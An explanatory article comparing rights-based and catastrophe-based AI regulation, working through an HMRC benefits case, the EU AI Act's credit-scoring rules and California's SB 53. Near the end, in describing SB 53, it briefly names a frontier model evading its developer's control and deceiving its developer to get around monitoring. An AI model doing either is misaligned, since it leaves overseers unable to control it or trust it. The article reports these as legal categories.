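# Rights-Based and Catastrophe-Based AI Regulation and the Harms Each Misses

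## What are the rights-based and catastrophe-based framings?

The rights-based framing treats government regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) as a way to protect legal rights such as privacy, equal treatment and due process (a fair procedure before an authority takes something away). It responds to the worry that a system will treat people unfairly, watch them without good reason, or make important decisions about them that nobody can explain or undo. The catastrophe-based framing treats regulation as a way to keep AI from contributing to rare events that kill many people or do enormous damage. Each framing can leave a law with blind spots, meaning harms that the law excludes by design.

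### A stopped payment and a blocked request

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a large search for people still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, matched claimants against airline data and passed on those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC stopped their payments at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an earlier pilot had also checked payroll records and removed the 12 percent of matches in which the claimant evidently still worked in Britain. For the full rollout HMRC moved this check to the end of the process because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the Irish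 land border now looked like emigrants. Travellers to most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and later cleared 59 percent of them, about 14,000, by confirming that the claimant was eligible or by finding payroll evidence. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000" in its main text and the 59 percent in a note. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that one of the families had a child who had a seizure before departure. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

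The other case, which has no victims, dates from September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic said that its systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, the application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research aimed to change how easily chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines. But it also said that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could help a skilled user with dangerous biology, and that it could not give the same assurance about its current ones. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes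 and Emerging Risks* records that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a large AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

It is hard to write one rule that would have helped in both situations. The British claimants needed a warning before the money stopped, someone to review their individual files, and a quick way to respond. These protections would not help against a pathogen, because nobody can complain about an epidemic that has not happened, and an appeal afterwards is pointless. It might help to require developers to test models before release, restrict dangerous uses and report near misses to a public authority. But that requirement would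 not have covered HMRC, whose scheme compared two databases and needed no advanced model.

The British case resembles more sophisticated systems in one respect, which is that an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, whereas a single official can misjudge only so many people. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that even a small error can therefore affect large parts of a population. When each infringement is minor or hard to detect, the result is a diffuse rights violation, and the total harm can be large even though no single victim has much reason to sue.

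### Where the framings come from

Rights-based AI law grew out of human rights, anti-discrimination and data protection law. It took from human rights law the idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere object for someone else's purposes. Anti-discrimination law contributed the list of attributes, such as sex, age, ethnic origin and religion, on which unequal treatment needs a justification. Data protection law owes much to a 1983 ruling on a census, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed a right to "informational self-determination", roughly a person's control over what others do with data about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 turned this into specific rights to find out how an organisation uses your data, have errors corrected and, with exceptions, object to decisions made solely by machine.

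The catastrophe-based framing has its legal roots in the control of dangerous industry. In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and the European Community then required operators of hazardous sites to work out what could go wrong, plan for it and inform the authorities, even if no one had yet been harmed. The framing also draws on writing about extreme AI risk. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could leave human intelligence far behind. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This literature deals with tail risks, which are unlikely but extremely severe outcomes, and with loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the limits set by its developer or user, or where people collectively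 lose the power to direct such systems.

The EU and the United States each have both rights-based and catastrophe-based laws, so the two framings do not divide by region. In the EU, the GDPR is rights-based, while a chapter of the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the United States, AI Law Tracker, a compliance database, lists both an Illinois law on AI in employment that amends the state's Human Rights Act and New York's RAISE Act on the safety of frontier models (broadly, those trained with the most computing power). California's SB 53, like the New York law, is catastrophe-based. In *Whose Precaution After All?*, Wiener (2003) warned against stereotypes of fearful Europeans and carefree Americans in the regulation of other risks.

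### Risk-based law, and the objection to weighing rights

A third term, risk-based regulation, causes a lot of confusion. It means rules that get stricter as the estimated probability and severity of harm rise. Protecting rights and preventing catastrophes are aims, while risk-based regulation is a method that a legislature can use for either.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) observe in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act leaves room for interpretation in probability, severity and the rule for combining them. The definition also doesn't specify which kind of harm to measure. The strictest rules will fall on uses such as hiring software if the harm is unlawful discrimination, and on the most capable models if it is mass death.

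The choice of *f* also matters. The familiar option is to multiply probability by severity, which gives the expected harm. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths and another is certain to cause ten. Multiplying gives ten expected deaths for each, so the two systems rank equally, while a rule that puts severity first ranks the first system as much riskier. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first. Harms to rights are even harder to calculate, because there is no agreed unit for measuring an affront to dignity or comparing it with a lost month of benefits.

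Some rights advocates argue that AI law should not weigh rights against other interests at all. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, which the digital rights organisation Access Now wrote before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, argues that risk assessment is a tool for companies to evaluate their own operations. Using it in AI law would have companies weigh their operational risks against other people's fundamental rights, which Access Now says "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". A practical objection is that a company that wants to sell a product has an incentive to rate its risk as low. Access Now also argues that some uses, such as remote biometric identification and automated gender "detection", are incompatible with human rights whatever the safeguards, and must be banned.

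The rights-based framing is modelled on the GDPR. Access Now quotes a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights under EU law "should be respected regardless of the level of the risks" involved. Orwat and colleagues similarly describe a rights-based approach as one whose rules apply whatever the presumed risk of the system. For instance, a person is entitled to correct a false record even if the record seems harmless.

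The practical objection has held up well. The AI Act lets providers of systems in listed sensitive areas escape the high-risk rules by declaring that their own product poses no significant risk, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which firms shape the measurement to get a lower classification. The objection in principle is harder to sustain in every case, because European law already balances rights against other rights and interests. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The freedom to conduct a business is itself a right in the EU Charter, so some conflicts are between rights. Even the GDPR, as Orwat and colleagues note, sometimes allows an organisation to process personal data without consent in pursuit of its own legitimate interests. But the fact that the law balances rights doesn't show that it should. The objection seems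 most convincing for the short list of uses that Access Now wants to ban, because the purpose of those systems is itself the violation, which leaves little to mitigate.

### Weak and strong precaution

Both framings also have to deal with harms that nobody can yet prove. Precaution means regulating an uncertain harm earlier or more strictly than the available proof requires. Wiener cites a catalogue of 19 interpretations of the precautionary principle, but two are enough for most purposes.

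The weak version holds that uncertainty is no reason to wait. Wiener's example is the Bergen Declaration of 1990, in which ministers agreed that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation. The strong version shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. Under the Wingspread Statement of 1998, that party must show that the environment and public health will be safe.

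Wiener criticizes both versions. He finds the weak version unobjectionable but not very helpful, because certainty is never complete and the question is which measure to take and at what cost. The strong version, he argues, can amount to a ban. If the proponent must show that an activity will cause no harm, medicine fails the test, and so does precautionary regulation, which can create new risks. Wiener acknowledges that this second criticism depends on the standard of proof. American law has long required a safety review before a new drug goes on sale, and drugs still reach the market.

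Either framing can use weak or strong precaution. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called this a "precautionary decision". This was weak precaution against a catastrophe, and Anthropic adopted it voluntarily. Access Now asks for something much closer to strong precaution to protect rights. It wants anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, in any field, to show through a mandatory impact assessment that the system does not violate human rights.

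### How to find a blind spot

Three questions are usually enough to locate a blind spot in an AI law.

The trigger for an AI law may be a type of use, the computing power behind a model, the size of a company or an accident. The law doesn't cover anything outside that trigger. For example, California's new rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses that the state's privacy statute covers, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may escape the rules for that reason.

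The two framings require different kinds of proof, and either kind can be unobtainable. Under a rights-based framing, a claimant may have to prove unequal treatment, but the evidence can be inside software that the claimant has no right to inspect. Under a catastrophe-based framing, a regulator may have to prove that a disaster is likely, but if the disaster is unprecedented, there may be no record from which to estimate its probability. It also matters who has to provide the proof. HMRC stopped payments first, then left claimants to prove that they had never gone abroad.

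*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) divides AI regulation into liability and sanctions for harmful behaviour, legal requirements that developers build into the system, and risk management. Liability usually comes last, and Orwat and colleagues see a weakness here in existing anti-discrimination and data protection law, which supports people only after they have noticed a violation and sought redress. Someone may never notice that an algorithm did not show them a job advertisement. Victims of a mass-casualty attack notice too late, so a law against such attacks needs an authority or the developer to act before anyone is harmed.

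A blind spot is a gap in the design of a law, and it differs from a failure to enforce one. The British case contains a design gap. HMRC needed approval from a government board to use the travel data after its pilot, but, as the National Audit Office found, the terms of that approval did not oblige it to report later changes in procedure. Dropping the early payroll check, the change that did much of the damage, therefore triggered no outside review. (HMRC's internal management failed as well, since nobody there formally assessed the risk.)

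Australia had the opposite problem. Wong and Mitchell report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that an automated system cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. The law already required human oversight of these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. It also found that the responsible department had still not set up a framework of digital protections that parliament had made compulsory more than three years earlier. Better drafting would not have helped these jobseekers, because the law was already in their favour.

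The boundary between lenient enforcement and a blind spot in the law can move. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding. For now the leniency is an enforcement choice, and the attorney general can still pursue a careless mistake. If the state cannot postpone the duties, the Chamber wants it to write the policy into the rules, with a chance to correct violations and with penalties for "knowing" and "repeated" violations limited to systemic or uncorrected failures. The law would then be lenient by design, and isolated errors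 would become a blind spot.

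## How does a rights-based AI law work?

Most data protection and anti-discrimination cases begin after someone has suffered a wrong. The EU AI Act tries to start earlier. It bans some uses of AI outright and, for a list of sensitive uses, makes companies and public bodies carry out checks before a system affects anyone. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. (A separate chapter on systemic-risk models belongs to the catastrophe-based framing.)

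The rules are taking effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the largest stage, rewrote several articles and added new bans.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Most general provisions, including complaints to authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
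| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Banned uses

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

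Many of the bans are narrower than they sound. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but the Act makes exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban doesn't cover gender, which Access Now had wanted included.

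Legislators writing the newest ban had to account for general image generators, which companies sell for ordinary purposes but some customers use to make nude images of people from photographs. Under the amended text, a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using the system for that purpose. The preamble describes these rules as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so the legislators weighed competing rights even when writing a prohibition.

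### Classifying a credit-scoring system

A loan application shows how the high-risk rules work. Suppose a software company launches a new credit-scoring system in January 2028 and sells it to a bank. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The Act applies only if the product is an AI system. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count, so the Act would not cover a scorecard in which bank staff decided how many points each answer earns. It probably would not have covered HMRC's comparison of two databases either, had EU law applied. This company's product qualifies because it uses data on past loans to predict which applicants are likely to default.

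The company must then check that none of the bans apply. A score based on income and repayment history is not social scoring, but one that penalised people for unrelated behaviour in their private lives might be.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The essential services area covers credit scoring of individuals but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. This exemption leaves a gap, because a fraud filter that wrongly rejects an applicant denies them a loan just as a wrong credit score would.

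The company cannot use the exemption for products that pose no significant risk, because the Act excludes any listed system that profiles people, and scoring someone's finances is profiling. The Commission has drafted guidance with examples for less obvious products (Digital Watch, *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*).

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends partly on when a system was launched. If the company had launched the same system in November 2027, the rules would not have applied to it unless its design later changed significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the company could keep selling an unchanged product to new banks for years. Providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. Two people refused a loan on the same day in 2032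 could therefore have different protection because one bank's software was older. This is another blind spot, and it could be large if routine retraining does not count as a significant change in design.

### What the provider must do

Before the sale, the company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It must check its training data for errors and bias, keep technical documentation, and build a system that logs its activity and that a person can oversee. It must also give the bank instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known limits.

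Checking for bias can create a conflict between two rights. To find out whether the system treats ethnic minorities worse, the company may need to know people's ethnicity, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act allows the company to use it where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In 2026 the EU extended this permission to deployers, so the bank may now run its own test, but the new provision does not require it to.

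The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. It does this itself for credit scoring. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems ever need an outside certifier. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

A company that follows official European standards is presumed to have complied with the law, but these standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Another, on risk management, is in draft. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, according to the European Trade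 Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

Product standards suit some of these requirements better than others. Engineers can agree on how to test a system's resistance to hacking, but it is much less clear that a technical committee should decide how large a gap in refusal rates between men and women is acceptable. Courts usually answer that question case by case.

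### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The bank must itself do a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the system. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' credit or price their life or health insurance. The first two groups must assess every listed high-risk system they use, except those for critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that sorts CVs with AI is also using a high-risk system, but doesn't have to do an assessment.

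The bank must describe how it will use the system, including how often and for how long. It must identify which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. But the supervisor does not have to approve them, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the bank must abandon its plan.

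On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the deployer's task relates to the provider's. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, all deployers required to carry out an assessment must use it, and an online version will help them fill it in.

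In a statement on these assessments, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI (2025)) called for a public consultation on the template, which is now under way. It also wanted the people who carry out assessments to have expertise in fundamental rights or to get help from someone who has it. Article 27 does not require this, so a bank can give the job to its ordinary compliance staff.

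The 2026 amendments may also have made the assessment easier to do badly. A bank that processes personal data on this scale usually also needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and it can now paste relevant parts of that document into the rights assessment to avoid duplicating work. But *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, in a note for the Commission's research directorate, found that the attention data protection assessments give to other rights in practice "is limited". A bank could describe its data security at length and barely consider whether the system disadvantages single mothers.

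*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a way to avoid this. The assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights, so excellent privacy protection can't cancel out discrimination. It is meant for applicants for EU research funding and includes a notice that it is not official EU guidance, so banks don't have to follow it.

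A bank that skips the assessment also faces an uncertain penalty. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaching certain duties, including a deployer's general duties under Article 26. These fines don't cover Article 27, which requires the assessment, so each member state has to decide the penalty for skipping it.

### When the bank refuses a loan

Suppose a self-employed translator applies for a loan. A credit register has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her file, so the system gives her a low score and the bank refuses the loan.

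Article 26 requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk AI system to help make the decision. The bank must also assign a trained person with the necessary authority to oversee the system. That person might catch the mistake, but the Act does not require anyone to review each refusal.

Article 86 gives her the right to an explanation. She can ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the bank answers properly, she should learn that an unpaid debt counted against her and realise that it isn't hers. The article does not entitle her to a correction, a second decision or the loan.

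For those, she has to turn to other laws. The GDPR lets her have the false record corrected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. People subject to such decisions can usually contest the result and demand that a human look at the case. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive also lets borrowers ask for human review when a lender used automated processing to assess them.

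She can complain to the supervisor under Article 85 if she thinks the bank or the software company broke the Act. The supervisor must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to rule on her case. The Act does not provide compensation either, so she would have to sue for it under the GDPR or national law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

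An applicant refused today probably could not rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86. The articles on complaints and explanations have formally applied since August 2026, but the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The translator's route to a remedy works fairly well because her problem is a factual error she can recognise. It would work less well if the system had read her file correctly but treated irregular income too harshly, since she would need to know how it treated other people.

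### Measuring harm to a right

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. An engineer can at least begin to estimate both for a fire or an injury, but Gasiola and colleagues show that this is much harder when the harm is to a right.

The probability of a harm depends on what the assessor counts as the event. If one application in a thousand ends in a wrongful refusal, the risk to each applicant looks small. But a bank that handles 50,000 applications a year should expect about 50 wrongful refusals and is almost certain to have at least one. A provider that wants a low risk rating can choose to assess the probability per applicant.

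Missing data give companies a second opportunity to understate risk. Some statisticians estimate probability only from past events, so an event that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards companies for collecting less data. The problem is especially bad in credit scoring, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records show the bad loans it made but not the good loans it wrongly turned down.

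Severity has no natural unit. Courts sometimes put a price on a violation. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But the Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. An assessor can often say that one interference is worse than another, even if they can't say by how much. Mantelero's four levels rank harms this way.

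They argue more broadly that the Act requires two balancing steps rather than a single calculation. The first compares the potential harm to rights with the system's purpose to estimate the risk that would exist without regulation. The second compares how much a ban or a set of duties would reduce that risk with what it would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The right category is then the least restrictive one that reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

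For credit scoring, the first step is to weigh possible discrimination and intrusion into people's finances against the benefits of lending to people who can repay. The purpose is legitimate, but the remaining risk is considerable. The second step is to compare ways of regulating it. A ban would stop useful lending tools and doing nothing would leave the risk as it is, while mandatory checks could reduce the risk without too great a burden. This puts credit scoring in the high-risk category, as the Act does. However, if a system violates the core of a right, no benefit can make up for it.

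This account of how the legislators arrived at their categories is convincing, but it is less helpful to a bank with a difficult case. Rankings cannot be added up, so the bank can't use them to decide whether one very serious violation outweighs a thousand moderate ones, or how much discrimination a cheaper loan is worth. Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political, and the danger of risk hacking is a good reason for the Commission to make that choice publicly.

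### Is the Act rights-based at all?

Critics have disputed the Act's reputation as a rights law on several grounds. Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, digital rights advocates who have worked for Access Now, say that it abandoned the GDPR's approach. The Act's text gives their claim considerable support. GDPR rights, such as the right to correct personal data, apply regardless of risk, but the AI Act's right to an explanation covers only listed high-risk uses. The Act also imposes almost no duties on systems that fall outside its prohibitions, high-risk rules and transparency rules.

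"Abandoned" is too strong, though. The amended Act states that, apart from specific exceptions, it does not affect the GDPR, and the translator would use both laws. The AI Act is better understood as an extra layer on top of the GDPR, which also imposes some duties only where the risk is high, including the data protection impact assessment. The criticism is strongest where the GDPR offers little protection, for instance when a system harms someone without processing their personal data.

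In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) go further and also criticize the GDPR. They argue that Europe has long used the language of rights to manage risk and keep institutions stable on a politically divided continent. Rights in EU technology law, they write, are "instruments of regulation, not [...] guiding principles". They mainly criticize Anu Bradford, a law professor whose 2023 book *Digital Empires* presents the EU model as driven by rights. They do not claim the American model is better, but they want the influence of Europe's rules to rest on evidence instead of the prestige of rights.

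Parts of the Act fit this account. Its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and its first recital mentions the functioning of that market before it mentions rights. When the EU delayed the high-risk rules for listed uses by 16 months, the recital justifying the new dates cited late standards, unready authorities and implementation costs. It did not discuss what people who were refused loans or jobs would lose in the meantime.

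Other parts of the Act fit Mei and Sag's account badly. An individual right to an explanation does little for institutional stability. The Act also gives equality bodies and other rights authorities access to documentation that companies must keep, and its new ban on intimate images rests on specific articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Their claim is also about motives, which the text of a law can only partly settle. Legislators may have wanted a stable market and still given the translator a right she can use. For someone in her position, the more damaging criticism is that the right is weak.

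Law professor Martin Ebers makes almost the opposite complaint in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the Act is not properly risk-based either, because it relies on fixed categories and does too little to weigh benefits against risks or to use empirical evidence. For example, a credit-scoring system that decides on €200 loans is in the same category as one that decides on mortgages. Because both profile people, neither provider can get out of that category by proving that its product is harmless.

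The Act does contain some real risk regulation. Providers must adjust their precautions to the risks of the particular system, and the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only after assessing its risk. Still, Ebers is largely right about the categories. Fixed categories may be an advantage from a rights perspective, since they are harder to manipulate than a company's estimate of its own risk. Making the Act more risk-based would give providers more of the discretion that worries Gasiola and colleagues.

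The Act is probably best described as using the methods of product safety law largely to protect rights. It imposes many duties on authorities and companies but gives the people it protects only a few new rights.

### The Council of Europe convention and Colorado's law

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that September, on the day it opened for signature. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

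The convention requires governments to make sure that people affected by AI have enough information to challenge important decisions and a real opportunity to complain. Governments must also assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no list of high-risk uses and no fines. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each government choose how to address the risks from other private companies. Someone applying to a private bank would therefore depend on national law.

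Colorado passed a narrower law in 2024, against algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those on loans, jobs and housing. It entitled a refused borrower to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. These rights offered the translator more than the AI Act does. But only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and a bank could count as compliant if its regulators already examined it under similar rules.

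Colorado's legislature postponed that law from February to June 2026, then replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's rules on credit scoring.

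## How does a catastrophe-based AI law work?

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) applies when a company trains a very large model, regardless of how customers later use it, whereas Colorado's law applies when software helps make a decision about a person. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the biggest developers to publish a document explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and to follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models also rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves.

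### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets one threshold for models and another for companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If that developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

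Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. However, a fixed threshold goes out of date. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of these may be far less capable than the best models of their time, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would unnecessarily regulate relatively benign models. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the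 legislature.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up with billions from investors but almost no sales could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring those duties, because the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The legislature seems to have knowingly accepted part of this risk. In its findings, it acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

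### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shortens this to 50 deaths in its summary, but the statute counts serious injuries too.) In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

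- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack probably does not count, because people were supervising the model. Sixty separate poisonings with one victim each do not count either, because they are not a single incident. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and it does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage. If a model unlawfully rejected a million job applicants, that harm would fall far outside the definition.

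### A model that can help build a weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before release, its testers find that the model can help a person with some chemistry training make a nerve agent, and that it supplies steps that published sources leave out. An attack with the agent could injure far more than 50 people, so the company has found a catastrophic risk.

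The company must already have a published safety framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the statute requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

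The company's next obligation therefore depends on what it has promised. If it has promised not to release such a model until outside experts confirm that the safeguards work, it breaks the law by releasing the model without their confirmation. If it has only promised to consider a delay, it can probably go ahead. It can also rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

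Some duties apply whatever the framework contains. By the time it releases a model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about the danger, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. If only its own staff use the model, the company doesn't have to publish a report, but it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

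SB 53 gives no state body the power to stop the release, order better safeguards or reject a weak framework. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or misleads the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 percent of this company's annual revenue. Nobody else can sue for that penalty, so victims of an attack would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence law.

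### Incidents and whistleblowers

The testers' discovery is not a critical safety incident, so SB 53's reporting deadlines do not apply to it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
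- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If thieves copied the company's model in March and the first victim died in June, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft in the meantime. The legislature narrowed some categories from an earlier version of the bill to cover only events that cause harm. This is an odd choice in a law about tail risks, because near misses may be the best evidence a regulator can get before a disaster.

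A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

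Since the company does not have to report the weapons finding as an incident, the state may first hear about it from an employee. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester could go to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's plans posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

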